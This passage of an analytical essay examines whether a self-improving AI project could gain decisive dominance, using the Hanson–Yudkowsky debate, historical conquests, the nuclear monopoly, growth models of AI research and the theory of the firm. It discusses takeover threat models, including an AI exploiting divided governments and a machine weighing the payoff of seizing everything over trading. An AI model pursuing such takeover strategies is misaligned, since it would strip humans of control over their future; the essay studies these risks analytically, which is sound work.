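The human brain is the best example in history of a modest change in design with enormous consequences. But it made a whole species dominant. The first person with a slightly better brain did not rule the others, and that person's descendants have competed with one another ever since. The case is therefore a better precedent for humans losing control to machines in general than for one machine ruling the rest. Yudkowsky also thought this could happen, with several AIs trading and reaching a compromise that left humanity out.

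### A few large insights or many small ones

Much of the dispute was about whether progress comes in large or small steps. Yudkowsky pointed to calculus, which made many physics problems much easier to solve. If intelligence depends on a few insights of that kind, a team that finds one could suddenly be far ahead. Hanson agreed that broad insights exist, but he thought that narrow ones were far more common and that a useful system needs many of them. In his view, a team with one brilliant idea would still depend on everyone else's small improvements.

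Hanson later compared minds to cities. Land in and around New York was worth about $5.5 trillion in 2002, mostly because of how the city is organised, which nobody fully understands. In principle, someone with a deep theory of cities could build a better one on cheap land and make trillions. Nobody expects this to happen, because cities work well by getting a lot of details right. Hanson thought the same was true of minds, but Yudkowsky disagreed.

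Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky drew different lessons from Eurisko, an AI program that Douglas Lenat wrote around 1980. Eurisko used rules of thumb that could modify other rules, including the rules for making modifications. It became champion at a war game called Traveller without having played a human before, and then it stopped finding improvements. Yudkowsky thought it lacked the abstract understanding that lets people skip most of a search. Lenat concluded that it had too little knowledge, and went on to build Cyc, a huge database of common-sense facts that people entered mostly by hand. Hanson found Lenat's view plausible. If a lack of knowledge is what holds AI back, a clever new design will not bring a sudden lead. Yudkowsky said that Cyc contained almost no real knowledge, because it could do hardly anything if you replaced its English words with random labels.

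Later events partly support both of them. Language models learn from text by a general method, with almost no facts entered by hand, which counts against Cyc's approach. But the method needed vast amounts of data and hardware, which fits Hanson's emphasis on content and resources.

### Small forces that conquered large states

Past conquests seem to show that an attacker needs only a small lead, though the debate said little about them. The essay *Cortes, Pizarro and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover* discusses three commanders of the early sixteenth century who defeated much larger forces.

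Hernán Cortés set out for Mexico in 1519 with 600 men, 16 horses and 10 cannon, according to Macmillan's *Spanish Conquest in the New World*. Two years later he held the Aztec capital, Tenochtitlán. Francisco Pizarro had fewer than 200 men when he captured the Inca ruler Atahualpa, who had an army of about 40,000 nearby. The Spaniards collected an enormous ransom, executed Atahualpa anyway and took the city of Cuzco in 1533, according to Macmillan's *Spanish Conquest of the Aztec and Inca Empires*. Spain then ruled both regions for nearly 300 years.

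The Spaniards had steel weapons, guns, horses and ocean-going ships, and their opponents had none of these. Pizarro could also follow the example of Cortés, who had already taken one emperor hostage, while Atahualpa had no reason to expect that tactic.

But these forces were large once their allies are counted. The Aztecs drove Cortés out of Tenochtitlán in 1520. He retook it after a three-month siege with the help of new Indian allies, according to Christianity Today's *Hernando Cortés*. Those allies numbered in the tens of thousands. Pizarro arrived at the end of an Inca civil war and recruited peoples who resented Inca rule. In both places, a few hundred foreigners took over a conflict between much larger local forces.

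Disease also helped the Spanish. Macmillan's *Spaniards Conquer Indian Empires* credits smallpox as much as military resources and strategy for the fall of Tenochtitlán. In Peru, an epidemic, probably also smallpox, killed Atahualpa's father and the chosen heir, which set off the civil war. Disease cannot be the whole explanation, since the forty thousand soldiers near Atahualpa had survived it. But the epidemic did more damage than the number of surviving soldiers suggests, because an empire that has just lost its ruler and his heir is much easier to divide.

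Afonso de Albuquerque is a better test of technology and skill, because disease gave the Portuguese no such advantage in the Indian Ocean. With about a thousand soldiers at a time, and more support from home than the other two had, he set out to seize the ports that controlled trade between Asia and Europe. He took Goa in 1510, with help from a local privateer, and Malacca in 1511. But his attack on Aden failed in 1513 and he did not secure Hormuz until 1515, so the essay's claim that he completed his plan by 1513 is generous. Portugal never conquered the large states inland, and in 1641 the Dutch took Malacca with ships and guns of their own.

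These conquests are good evidence that a group can take over without first outproducing the rest of the world. A moderate lead was enough to win a region whose people were divided and had never met such an enemy. An AI could also play rival governments against each other, and it would be immune to human disease. However, Spain and Portugal gained no comparable power over France or England, which had similar weapons, and an AI with rivals of nearly equal ability would be in the same position.

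### The American nuclear monopoly

The United States tested an atomic bomb in July 1945 and the Soviet Union tested one in August 1949, so the American monopoly lasted just over four years. During the 2008 debate, the economist James Miller reminded Hanson that the mathematician John von Neumann had advocated exploiting it with a first strike on the Soviet Union. The American government instead proposed international control of atomic energy in 1946. The Soviet Union rejected the terms, and the United States did not use its bombs to stop the Soviet programme.

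The United States probably did not have a decisive strategic advantage during its nuclear monopoly, so its restraint is weak evidence that a power with one may decline to use it. For the first two years it had at most a few dozen bombs. Propeller-driven aircraft would have had to carry them past Soviet defences, and the Soviet army might have overrun much of Western Europe in response. The monopoly did not stop the Soviet Union from blockading West Berlin in 1948, so it was probably not enough to let the United States rule the world.

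Disease played no part in this case. Allies both strengthened and restrained the United States, because American bombers needed bases in countries such as Britain, and those countries would have suffered most from a Soviet counterattack.

Espionage helped shorten America's lead, and the first Soviet bomb closely followed an American design. Carl Shulman, another guest in the debate, pointed out that many of the scientists had sympathised with communism, and that the same project had kept its secrets from the Nazis much better. An AI project might need fewer people and so have fewer potential spies. But a thief who copied the finished program would have a working system, while the Soviet Union still had to build reactors and factories to use the information its spies brought home.

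The greatest difference between atomic bombs and AI is that a bomb does not help to design the next one. Yudkowsky imagined emulations, computer models of particular human brains, that ran ten thousand times faster than people. They could do about a year of thinking in fifty minutes. A lead of three and a half hours would give them as much thinking time as the whole four-year nuclear monopoly, though factories and physical experiments would not speed up to match.

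American leaders also had voters, allies and consciences to consider. Yudkowsky thought that a machine indifferent to people would just compare payoffs, which he illustrated with invented values of 10 for sharing and trading and 1,000 for taking the universe. Hanson replied that a machine would of course fight if it saw itself in a total war, but that Yudkowsky had not shown why an AI would see itself that way. American restraint shows only what one human government did with an uncertain advantage, so it does not settle their disagreement.

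### Britain's industrial lead

In Hanson's scenario of a world with emulations, the leading nation might at most dominate the world as much as Britain once did. Around 1860, Britain had about 2 per cent of the world's people but made roughly half of the world's iron and used nearly half of its raw cotton.

Britain tried to keep its industrial methods to itself. It prohibited skilled workers from emigrating until 1824 and kept some restrictions on exporting machinery until 1843. These laws did not work very well. Samuel Slater, who had trained in an English cotton mill, memorized the designs, sailed to the United States in 1789 and helped to found the American textile industry. Britain's industrial lead lasted about a century, and by 1900 both the United States and Germany made more steel.

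Industrial strength helped Britain expand its empire, but it did not start the expansion. The East India Company gained control of Bengal after a battle in 1757, before factories became widespread, and most of the soldiers in its later wars were Indian. Disease weakened the peoples of Australia before British settlement spread, but it does not explain the conquest of India.

A lead gives less advantage when the economy grows slowly. Britain's economy grew by about 2 per cent a year in the nineteenth century, which doubles output every 35 years, so being fifty years ahead meant being less than three times as productive. Hanson thought the first successful emulation project would be at most about a year ahead of its competitors, but that the economy might then double every month. At that rate, output would grow by a factor of about 4,000 in a year.

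Hanson could answer that the leader would not be alone in growing that fast, because it would trade with other firms and they would grow too, as he had argued in "Dreams of Autarky". Shulman doubted that a government would let this happen. The government could nationalise the project, give it a large share of the country's computers and run copies of loyal researchers on them, who would improve themselves in secret. British industry depended on exports, so its history is a poor guide to a leader that refuses to trade.

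### The size of empires

No empire has ruled the world. The British Empire, the largest, held about a quarter of the world's land around 1920, and most of it had become independent by 1970. The Mongols conquered about a sixth of the world's land, but their empire began to split in 1260, little more than fifty years after Genghis Khan founded it.

Spain was so far from Peru that letters took months, so officials in Peru had to make many decisions on their own. Officials also had their own ambitions. In 1520 the governor of Cuba sent an army to arrest Cortés, who defeated it and recruited most of its men. The Spanish crown later limited Cortés's power because he had become too rich and popular, according to Christianity Today.

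Faster messages were not enough to hold empires together. Mongol relay riders could cover 200 kilometres in a day, but Genghis Khan's grandsons still fought over the succession. Britain had a direct telegraph line to India by 1870 and still lost India in 1947, after a long independence movement and two expensive wars against rival powers. Empires also relied on local soldiers and officials, which made the empires cheaper to run but vulnerable when those people changed sides. Outside the Americas and the Pacific, disease usually did little to make large empires possible.

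Shulman argued in the debate that copying could remove the problem of disloyal officials. Copies of one emulated person would begin with the same aims, and their owner could test them thoroughly and regularly restore them from an earlier version. Hanson replied that twins fight and that ideological movements break into factions. Restoring an old version also erases whatever the copy has learned in its post. Even if Shulman was right about the officials, the empire would still face rival powers and subjects who wanted to govern themselves. The history of empires is therefore more useful as evidence about those two obstacles than about disloyal officials.

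### How the choice of cases affects the conclusion

Cortés, Pizarro and Afonso are famous because they won. Pánfilo de Narváez, who had led the army that failed to arrest Cortés, landed in Florida in 1528 with about 300 men, and only four of them reached Mexico. Three successes would be easy to find whether half of all such expeditions had succeeded or only one in twenty. These three show that a small force can sometimes conquer a large state, but estimating how often would require counting all the attempts, including those that left few records.

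The lack of any past world ruler is also weaker evidence than it seems that no state could become one. If a state had gained permanent control of the world centuries ago, people would not now be asking whether that could happen, so anyone who asks will be looking back on a history in which it did not.

Whether the Industrial Revolution is an example of dominance also depends on who counts as the winner. Industrial countries as a group came to dominate the others, but the first country to industrialize gradually lost its lead.

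In 2012 Yudkowsky complained about "reference class tennis", in which each side keeps returning to its favourite comparison. He preferred to reason from causes, as in his 1998 calculation of how hardware progress would speed up once machines did the research.

Hanson answered in 2013 that he used the past only as a weak starting point. Dozens of factors had come and gone over the last few million years, but growth had jumped suddenly and lastingly only three times, with the arrival of humans, farming and industry. He therefore thought it unlikely that one more factor, such as the ability of AIs to redesign themselves, would cause another jump. This is a reasonable way to estimate how rare such jumps are, but three cases are too few to show how evenly the gains from the next one would spread, and none involved a mind that could be copied. Hanson himself gave a 25% to 50% chance that the next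 transition would break the pattern.

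## Growth models of self-improving AI

Economists can model what makes an economy grow and work out what changes when machines do the work, instead of comparing AI with past events. One of the earliest attempts is Hanson's 1998 paper *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*.

### From machine workers to machine researchers

Hanson started from a standard equation in which output depends on technology, labour, computers and other capital. His one change was to add machine labour to human labour, because sufficiently capable machines could fill human jobs. He assumed that the human population grows by 1.5 per cent a year, general technology improves by 1 per cent a year and the price of computers halves every two years.

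As long as machines cost more than the people they would replace, output in the model doubles every 16 years, roughly as in the real world economy. Once machines are cheap enough to hire, output doubles every 18 months, because labour is no longer the one input that nobody can manufacture. Its price halves every two years, and investors can build as much of it as they can pay for. Wages then fall as fast as computer prices, though people who own a steady share of the capital still get richer. Growth is slower if customers insist on human service in some jobs, and in one version of this case output doubles every 27 months.

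Hanson's main model fixes the rate of technical progress in advance, so its machines do no research. He also tried a variant in which technology improves with production experience, and its results were very sensitive to small changes. Human labour starts with a weight of 0.25 in the equation. When machines take over enough work to lower that weight to 0.241, the doubling time falls from 16 years to 13 months, and at 0.24 growth accelerates without limit.

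In both versions of the model, Hanson assumed competitive wages and investors who move their money until every kind of capital earns the same return. The model can therefore represent accelerating growth across a whole economy, but not one project pulling far ahead of the others.

Yudkowsky objected in 2013 that Hanson's paper includes no agent smarter than every living person, so it cannot show whether such an agent would invent an even smarter one. He restated the problem as "returns on cognitive reinvestment", meaning how much more ability an AI gains by applying its existing ability to making larger, faster or better-designed minds. He placed a "combustion" between the fizzle and the explosion, and attributed this view roughly to Hanson. In a combustion, AI gradually speeds up the world economy, but no single system contributes more than a tiny share of the progress in computer science.

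Fermi's reactor also shows why the delay between rounds of improvement matters. About 0.6 per cent of its neutrons emerged late, from fragments that took time to decay. Without them, k would have been 0.9946 and the reaction would have died away. If the prompt neutrons alone had given a k of 1.0006, output would have doubled every tenth of a second instead of every two minutes. Yudkowsky drew a similar distinction between gains in AI that must wait for new chip factories and gains that a program can use almost at once, such as better code or rented hardware.

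### The growth equation

Most later models adapt an equation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995. Let A be software efficiency, meaning how much useful work a given amount of computing power can do, and let E be research effort. Then, with a constant c:

growth rate of A = c × E^λ × A^(−β)

The exponent λ accounts for researchers duplicating one another's work. If λ is 0.6, doubling the number of researchers makes progress only about 52 per cent faster. The exponent β accounts for ideas getting harder to find. If β is 0.5, each doubling of efficiency cuts the growth rate from the same research effort by 29 per cent.

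While people do the research, E grows only as fast as companies can hire. Once AI does all of it on a fixed stock of computers, doubling the efficiency of the software doubles the number of AI researchers those computers can run. E is then proportional to A, so the growth rate of A is proportional to A^(λ−β). The returns to research, r, are the ratio λ/β. Growth speeds up if r is greater than one and slows down if it is less than one.

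The table compares two cases with β at 0.5, starting when efficiency takes a year to double. Each doubling takes 93 per cent as long as the one before if λ is 0.6, and 107 per cent as long if λ is 0.4.

| | λ = 0.6, r = 1.2 | λ = 0.4, r = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| First doubling | 12 months | 12 months |
| Tenth doubling | 6.4 months | 22.4 months |
| All ten doublings (about 1,000-fold) | 7.5 years | 13.9 years |

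In the accelerating case, the equation gives infinite efficiency after about 15 years, so it must stop describing reality before then. But for the first few years, an observer could hardly tell the two cases apart. Whether growth speeds up or slows down depends on r, but how quickly it does so also depends on β and the starting pace.

The equation counts researchers regardless of how good they are. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, points out that this implies enough first-year students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. Toby Ord's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* describes the result as a "labour explosion", since the AI becomes cheaper to run but no more intelligent. Ord treats it as something of a lower bound, because an AI could also work on making its successors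 smarter.

### What a head start is worth

If its advances don't leak, a company is 1.19 times (2^(3/12)) as capable as a rival three months behind when capability doubles yearly, and 8 times (2^3) as capable when it doubles monthly. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) warn for this reason that small gaps in technical skill between companies could become large gaps in power.

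The lead also changes as growth speeds up or slows down. Suppose two projects have the same computers and follow the same curve, but one is three months behind. Over the ten doublings in the table, the leader's advantage grows from about 18 per cent to 39 per cent if r is 1.2, and shrinks from about 20 per cent to 9 per cent if r is 0.8.

An advantage in computing power lasts longer than a head start. If r is 0.8 and one project always has twice as many computers, its software will be 4.4 times as efficient as its rival's after 14 years, and eventually 16 times, even though growth is slowing for both. So a low r is not enough to protect the follower, who also needs comparable hardware or access to the leader's ideas.

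Leaks shrink a leader's advantage. With r at 1.2 and equal computers, a small gap, measured in doublings, takes about ten doubling times to double. The lead stays the same if leaks alone would halve the gap in that time. If capability doubles yearly, that takes ten years, and software secrets rarely last that long. A careful company or government might manage to keep them for the ten months it takes when capability doubles monthly. Faster growth therefore makes secrecy more effective and each month of lead more valuable.

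Ben Hoffman argues in *Modeling intelligence as a project-specific factor of production* that self-improvement favours a single winner only if it is the fastest route to a better AI and its gains stay inside the project. If developers share their algorithms or license them for a fee, anyone with enough money can assemble a leading system. If an AI can improve faster by trading than by working on itself, its progress depends on the progress of everyone it trades with.

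Hoffman then models an AI that designs its own software but buys its hardware. If its ability depends on the product of the two, it should spend half its effort on software and half on earning money for hardware. The split stays the same when hardware gets cheaper or wages rise. If software counts for twice as much as hardware, the software share rises to two-thirds. Such an AI would keep trading as long as it kept growing, but selling its labour would not give customers its algorithms. It could therefore widen its lead while trading, a case that Hanson's argument about the division of labour does not cover.

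In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) suggest that a state could similarly turn a modest lead in military research into a decisive one, for example in cyberwarfare. But they note that capabilities might spread fast enough to preserve existing checks on power.

### Estimates of the returns to research

Researchers usually estimate r by comparing the growth rates of effort and efficiency. If efficiency has grown steadily, then E^λ × A^(−β) must have stayed constant, so efficiency has doubled λ/β times for each doubling of effort. r is therefore easier to estimate than λ or β alone, given good data on both effort and efficiency.

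Ideas have become harder to find. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), Nicholas Bloom and colleagues found that keeping chip density doubling at its usual pace had come to require more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. They found the same pattern in agriculture and medicine. This pattern does not show that r is below one, although people often cite it as evidence against an intelligence explosion. An eighteenfold increase in research effort is just over four doublings, and chip density doubled about twenty times in the same period, which makes r about five. Even so, chip research could not have produced runaway growth by itself, because better chips did not do the work of chip researchers.

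Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, argues in *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* that software is a closer match for AI research. Ege Erdil and colleagues at the group estimated an r of 0.83 for computer chess. Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill looked at computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (2025). Taken together, their ranges include values both below and above one. Tom Davidson and Thomas Houlden also used computer vision in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI.

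| Source | What it measures | Central r | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil and colleagues | Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
| Davidson and Houlden | Computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
| Tadepalli | Efficiency of running AI models | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |

Most of the central estimates are above one, but most of the ranges include values below one. The data are also poor. Ho and Whitfill call their measures of research input and output "very imperfect" and argue that experiments would settle more than further estimates from old records.

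Estimates of r for language models depend heavily on how fast the software has improved. Cunningham and colleagues assume that efficiency and research inputs have both tripled each year, which gives an r of one. But the estimates of yearly progress they list run from 1.5-fold, for the initial training of small models, to tenfold, for the whole process of building a model. If inputs triple each year, the lowest estimate gives an r of 0.37, which predicts a slowdown, and the highest gives an r of 2.1, which predicts a rapid acceleration. Research input is also hard to measure, since staff counts for AI companies usually include people who do no research.

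Forethought used simulations to estimate how fast AI would progress after AI research was fully automated. With computing power held constant, progress averaged over a year could easily be more than three times as fast as it has been recently, and possibly more than ten times as fast. A thirtyfold speedup would require a major change of method. Because better software accounts for only about half of recent progress, making three years of overall progress in one year would require fitting six years of software progress, at the recent rate, into that year.

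Erdil and Matthew Barnett doubt that such a burst would raise efficiency by more than a factor of ten, while Davidson and Houlden expect several factors of ten. Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, in their work for the *AI 2027* scenario, predict a faster explosion than most of the Forethought simulations do. One reader of Davidson and Houlden's post worried that people would mistake the formal presentation for evidence. That criticism is fair for the precise figures, since many of the inputs are guesses, but the simulations are more useful for showing which guesses matter most.

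Chan and colleagues calculate that if r stayed between 1.2 and 1.9 and nothing else slowed research, progress would become ten times as fast within about a year and a half. This timetable depends on more than r. In the example with β at 0.5 and r at 1.2, growth becomes ten times as fast after 33 doublings.

### The newest estimates

All these calculations begin after AI has taken over the research. Two papers from autumn 2026 examine what happens while people still do part of it.

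Tadepalli separates AI's efficiency from its capability, the share of research tasks it can do at all. Suppose AI does 90 per cent of the tasks at almost no cost, and people do the rest. If research requires every task in a fixed proportion, it can become at most ten times as productive, because people still do a tenth of the work. If more work on one task can partly make up for less on another, the limit is higher, at about 370 times for the degree of substitution Tadepalli considers most likely. For AI progress to keep accelerating, AI has to take over the remaining human tasks fast enough to keep raising this limit.

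Learning new tasks without becoming more efficient is not enough either, because the AI's fixed stock of computers then has to cover more kinds of work and the number of AI researchers does not grow. The model therefore has two values of r, one for each kind of progress, and both have to exceed one.

Tadepalli estimates the value for capability from the length of the tasks that AI models can complete. It comes to 3.45, compared with 1.07 for efficiency, so efficiency is the likelier bottleneck. When he drew the inputs at random from their plausible ranges 200,000 times, both values exceeded one in 49 per cent of draws. This figure depends on the ranges he chose and on the model being right, so it is not the probability of an explosion. Measuring the rate of efficiency progress more accurately would help most, because none of the fifth of draws with the slowest progress led to an explosion,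 while 85 per cent of the fastest fifth did.

Cunningham and colleagues ask how much a better model has to help researchers before progress sustains itself. They measure ability on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, and put the threshold at a 15 per cent gain in research productivity for each additional point. They compare this with a survey in which Anthropic's engineers said that the company's Claude models had made them four times as productive. Claude had gained 16 points since early 2025, so the reported gain is about 9 per cent per point, compounded. They think this figure is probably too high, but they expect the true figure to be rising. On this evidence, self-sustaining acceleration had not begun by September 2026, although AI was already doing a growing share of the work.

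### Scarce computing power

Researchers also need computers to test their ideas. If AI multiplies the number of researchers but not the number of computers, the new researchers may spend most of their time waiting for experiments to run.

How much this matters depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily a company can replace one input with another. If σ is zero, researchers and computing power are useful only in fixed proportions, like left and right shoes. The higher σ is, the more extra thinking can make up for missing experiments. The table shows how adding researchers affects research output if computing power stays the same and both inputs start out equally important.

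| σ | Output with 100 times the researchers | Output with unlimited researchers |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.98 times as much | 2 times as much |
| 1 | 10 times as much | No limit |
| 2 | 30 times as much | No limit |

When σ is below one, a software-only explosion requires β to be negative, meaning that ideas get easier to find as software improves. Human researchers could then have caused an explosion without AI, a possibility that Whitfill and Wu (2025) consider fairly implausible (*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*).

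Whitfill and Wu tried to measure σ from the choices of four AI companies, OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek, between 2014 and 2024. Computing power became much cheaper relative to researchers' pay over that period. If companies can easily substitute computing power for researchers, they should have bought far more of it per employee. They did, and the estimate of σ was 2.58.

However, the largest AI models also grew enormously, and an idea that works in a small model may fail in a big one. When Whitfill and Wu counted experiments near the size of the largest models instead of raw computing power, each experiment had become more expensive, and the estimate of σ fell to about zero. So the same 27 yearly observations imply that limited computing power is either no great obstacle to an explosion or enough to stop it almost completely, depending on the measure.

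The data cannot show which version is right. Whitfill and Wu had to assume, from one news report about OpenAI in 2024, that research used a third as much computing power as training at every company in every year. This assumption fixes the number of large experiments, which is a serious problem for the version that produced the low estimate. The ratio may also be wrong, since Cunningham and colleagues cite a later estimate that final training runs took only 10 per cent of OpenAI's research and development computing in 2024 and that experiments took most of the rest.

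The case where σ equals one lies between these two results. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) models technological research this way and gives cognitive labour a weight of 0.7, because labour accounts for about 70 per cent of spending on research and development. With that weight, growth accelerates only if r exceeds 1/0.7, or about 1.43. Of the central estimates in the earlier table, only the one for language models, 1.89, is above this threshold. The threshold may be higher for AI companies, which spend unusually heavily on computers. If labour has a weight of one third, r has to exceed three.

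One reply is that better researchers need fewer experiments. They can choose more promising ideas, design more careful tests and extrapolate from small models to large ones. If a test at a thousandth of full size is just as informative, a company can run a thousand experiments with the resources it would have used for one. But Whitfill and Wu point out that a fixed ability to extrapolate provides only a one-time gain. To sustain the acceleration, AI would have to keep getting better at learning from small tests. Chan and colleagues report that people can already extrapolate from very small scales in some cases, but nobody knows how far this can go.

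More efficient software lets a company run a small experiment with fewer computers, but it also makes the best full-size model more capable, so the small experiment may be as far behind that model as before. Some improvements are also useful only at a large scale. In an extreme example from Cunningham and colleagues, better software raises ability only up to a limit set by the available training hardware, and further gains require more computers.

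Progress could also be uneven. If two parts of a training process each cost $50 million and AI makes one of them a hundred times cheaper, the total falls from $100 million to $50.5 million, so overall efficiency less than doubles. Cunningham and colleagues expect uneven spurts of progress because AI improves fastest at work that a computer can check automatically. A company could pull far ahead in writing efficient code while staying close to its rivals in biology or persuasion, where feedback is slower and data are harder to get. Such a lead is less useful for taking over the world than a lead in general ability.

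### Growth through chips and the wider economy

Computing power can also grow. The world's stock of AI computing has doubled about every seven months since 2022, according to World Commerce Review's *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*. AI could help design better chips and build more factories, and the income it earns could pay for both. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) combines these effects in a simulation. Automating all software research and only 5 per cent of the work in other sectors led to infinite growth within six years. Bottlenecks did not prevent this if automation spread fast enough.

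Forethought's *Once AI research is automated will AI progress accelerate* gives rough subjective odds that each source of feedback could sustain acceleration by itself: 50 per cent for software, 65 per cent for chip design and 80 per cent for chip production. The order matters for dominance because software, which has the lowest odds, is the only one of the three that a single project could plausibly keep to itself. Chip production depends on many suppliers in several countries, who would share in the growth and could refuse to sell. An explosion that needs more chips would therefore look more like Hanson's economy-wide speed-up, unless one government controlled most of the supply chain.

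### How long each round takes

The equations so far treat improvement as continuous, but a new model improves research only after someone has built it. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* calls the time from one model to the next the generation time. It proves that if the generation time never falls below some positive minimum, ability cannot become infinite in a finite time, however much each generation improves on the last. This is because only finitely many generations fit into any finite period, and each adds a finite amount. Growth could still be faster than exponential.

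Chan and colleagues note that training a leading model can currently take three months or more. Developers can improve an existing model much faster through further training, or within seconds by changing the software that connects it to its tools. Designing a replacement for the machines that print the most advanced chips could take decades. Ord expects the quick gains to run out soon unless the slower parts of the process also improve.

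A rival three months behind is one generation behind if each generation takes three months. If the leader shortens the generation time to a week, the same rival is thirteen generations behind. The leader's advantage stops growing once the generation time reaches its minimum, provided each generation improves on the last by the same proportion.

*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* also considers what happens when AI approaches a ceiling in algorithms, training data or available hardware. Progress slows, and a follower under the same ceiling catches up even if nothing leaks. A leader that doubled its ability every month would have an eightfold advantage over a rival three months behind, but only until it neared the ceiling. If that happened after two years, the leader would have two years and perhaps a few months more to turn its advantage into lasting control.

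## Economic theory of how large an organisation can grow

A project that pulled far ahead in AI research would still need factories, power stations, sales staff and perhaps soldiers before it controlled much. It could run all of these itself or buy most of what it needed from others. Economists have studied this choice since the 1930s in the theory of the firm.

### Why firms exist and why they stop growing

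In *The Nature of the Firm* (1937), the economist Ronald Coase asked why companies have managers. Economists usually explained production as directed by prices. If steel earns more in one use than in another, it moves there without anyone giving an order. But an employee normally changes departments because a manager told them to. If prices could direct all work at no cost, managers would be unnecessary.

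Coase argued that firms exist because using a market takes effort. A buyer has to find out what sellers charge, then negotiate and sign a contract for each exchange. Longer contracts save some of this effort, but a buyer can't know today what help he will want next year. Under an employment contract, the worker agrees to follow instructions within certain limits, and the employer can decide on the instructions later.

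Managing work inside a firm can be cheaper than buying it on the market, but Coase thought that managing gets more expensive as a firm grows. Each further activity costs more to organise, and managers more often use people and materials poorly. Large firms may also have to pay more for staff, since many people would rather run a small business than a department of a big one. One firm therefore doesn't end up doing everything, because a firm stops expanding when one more transaction would cost as much to manage as to leave to the market or to another firm.

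Suppose the bakery chain spends $5,000 a month on finding, negotiating with and checking up on a flour mill. If owning the mill would add only $3,000 a month in management costs, the chain should buy it. Buying the farm that grows the wheat would then save another $5,000 a month, but it would add $8,000 in management costs because the managers now have a mill to run as well, so the chain should not buy the farm.

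Coase expected management costs to rise fastest when a firm's activities were far apart, unlike one another or exposed to changing prices. An organisation that ran the whole world economy would have all these problems in an extreme form. He also noticed that markets could exist with only one firm, which would do all the work that needs managers and buy everything else from individuals. There are many firms only because the cost of managing or hiring rises as a firm grows, so for AI the question is how quickly those costs would rise.

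### Knowledge and control in a hierarchy

Managing gets harder partly because head office doesn't know enough. In *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, Hayek (1945) argued against central planning by governments, but his argument also applies to companies. Much of the knowledge needed for production is specific to a time and place, such as which machine is idle this afternoon or which customer would accept a late delivery. People cannot send all of this to a central board, and statistics leave out small differences that may matter a great deal. Hayek concluded that the people on the spot should decide, using prices to learn what they need to know about the rest of the economy. If a tin mine closes, for example, the price of tin rises, and users economise without needing to know why.

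A firm's leaders also lose some control as it grows. Williamson (1967) modelled this loss in *Hierarchical Control and Optimum Firm Size*. A manager can supervise only so many people, so a larger firm needs more layers, and each layer carries out only part of what the one above intended.

Suppose each manager supervises ten people and 90 per cent of what the top manager intends survives each step down the hierarchy. A firm with 1,000 workers has three steps from top to bottom, so 73 per cent of the intention reaches the workers (0.9³). A firm with a million workers has six steps, so only 53 per cent does. A thousand firms of a thousand workers would get 37 per cent more useful work out of the same million people. They would need almost the same number of managers, 111,000 compared with 111,111, so the difference comes from lost control and not from salaries.

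How much of this loss is inevitable depends on how managers supervise. Calvo and Wellisz (1978), in *Supervision, Loss of Control, and the Optimum Size of the Firm*, showed that extra layers of management need not limit a firm's size if employees cannot tell when someone is checking their work. A limit can appear when they can tell, which suggests that much of the problem is motivation.

Williamson later traced the costs of size to four causes. Narrow jobs make people care less about the organisation as a whole, senior managers lose touch with the outside world, salaries motivate people less than ownership does, and messages change as they pass between layers. *Bureaucratic Limits of Firm Size* (Canbäck, 2004) tested this account on 784 large American manufacturers and found that these costs rose with size and hurt performance, but that economies of scale offset much of the damage.

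### Limits that would also apply to machines

Most of these causes arise from human traits. Hadfield and Koh (2025), in *An Economy of AI Agents*, argue that the obstacles to unlimited growth seem intrinsic to human firms. People communicate slowly and know more than they can put into words. Most also dislike work, so someone has to monitor or reward them. An AI agent could pass all its working notes to another almost instantly, and its developers could try to give it a goal that leaves no reason to shirk. If 99.9 per cent of an instruction survived each step, the six-layer firm would lose only 0.6 per cent of it.

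This assumes that the agents share the organisation's goal. Hadfield and Koh also warn that nobody can be sure what a trained AI system is optimising. An organisation has to monitor members whose aims it does not know, whether they are people or AI systems.

Some limits would apply to any organisation. Hayek's local facts still start out in one place, and someone or something has to notice them, decide which ones matter and pass them on. AI reduces this work but doesn't eliminate it, and over very large distances the speed of light adds the delays that Sandberg calculated. The number of possible connections also grows roughly with the square of the number of members, so ten members form 45 pairs and a thousand form 499,500. (*Reliable agent engineering should integrate machine-compatible organizational principles* (Xian, Gabison and colleagues, 2025) incorrectly calls this growth exponential.)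 A hierarchy avoids most of these connections but adds layers.

Xian and colleagues note that firms face diseconomies of scale partly because they cannot copy a good manager. A firm that runs on software can copy its managers, though not its land or customers. But the copies share the same blind spots. If a thousand people each estimate next year's sales, many of their errors cancel out, whereas a thousand copies of one program may all make the same error. Hadfield and Koh expect such correlated mistakes to make the economy more fragile when many firms use the same agent.

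Hayek's argument applies less to a single owner than to a single planner. As Coase observed, a department store can let its departments bid for floor space instead of assigning it. A very large AI firm could likewise leave decisions to millions of local agents that trade at internal prices. This is difficult in human companies because department heads exaggerate their needs, but agents with a common goal would have less reason to. The firm would be one organisation without a central board making all its decisions, much as Bostrom's singleton could contain many minds.

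### Competence and coordination

Imas, Koh and Legg (2026), in *Organizing Intelligence*, modelled an economy in which people and AI agents form firms, separately or together. All three work at Google DeepMind, which Legg co-founded. Koh also co-wrote the paper with Hadfield, so the two papers are not independent.

Their model separates competence from coordination. Competence is how well an agent does tasks such as coding or writing. Coordination is how well it works with others, which determines how well output per member holds up as a firm grows.

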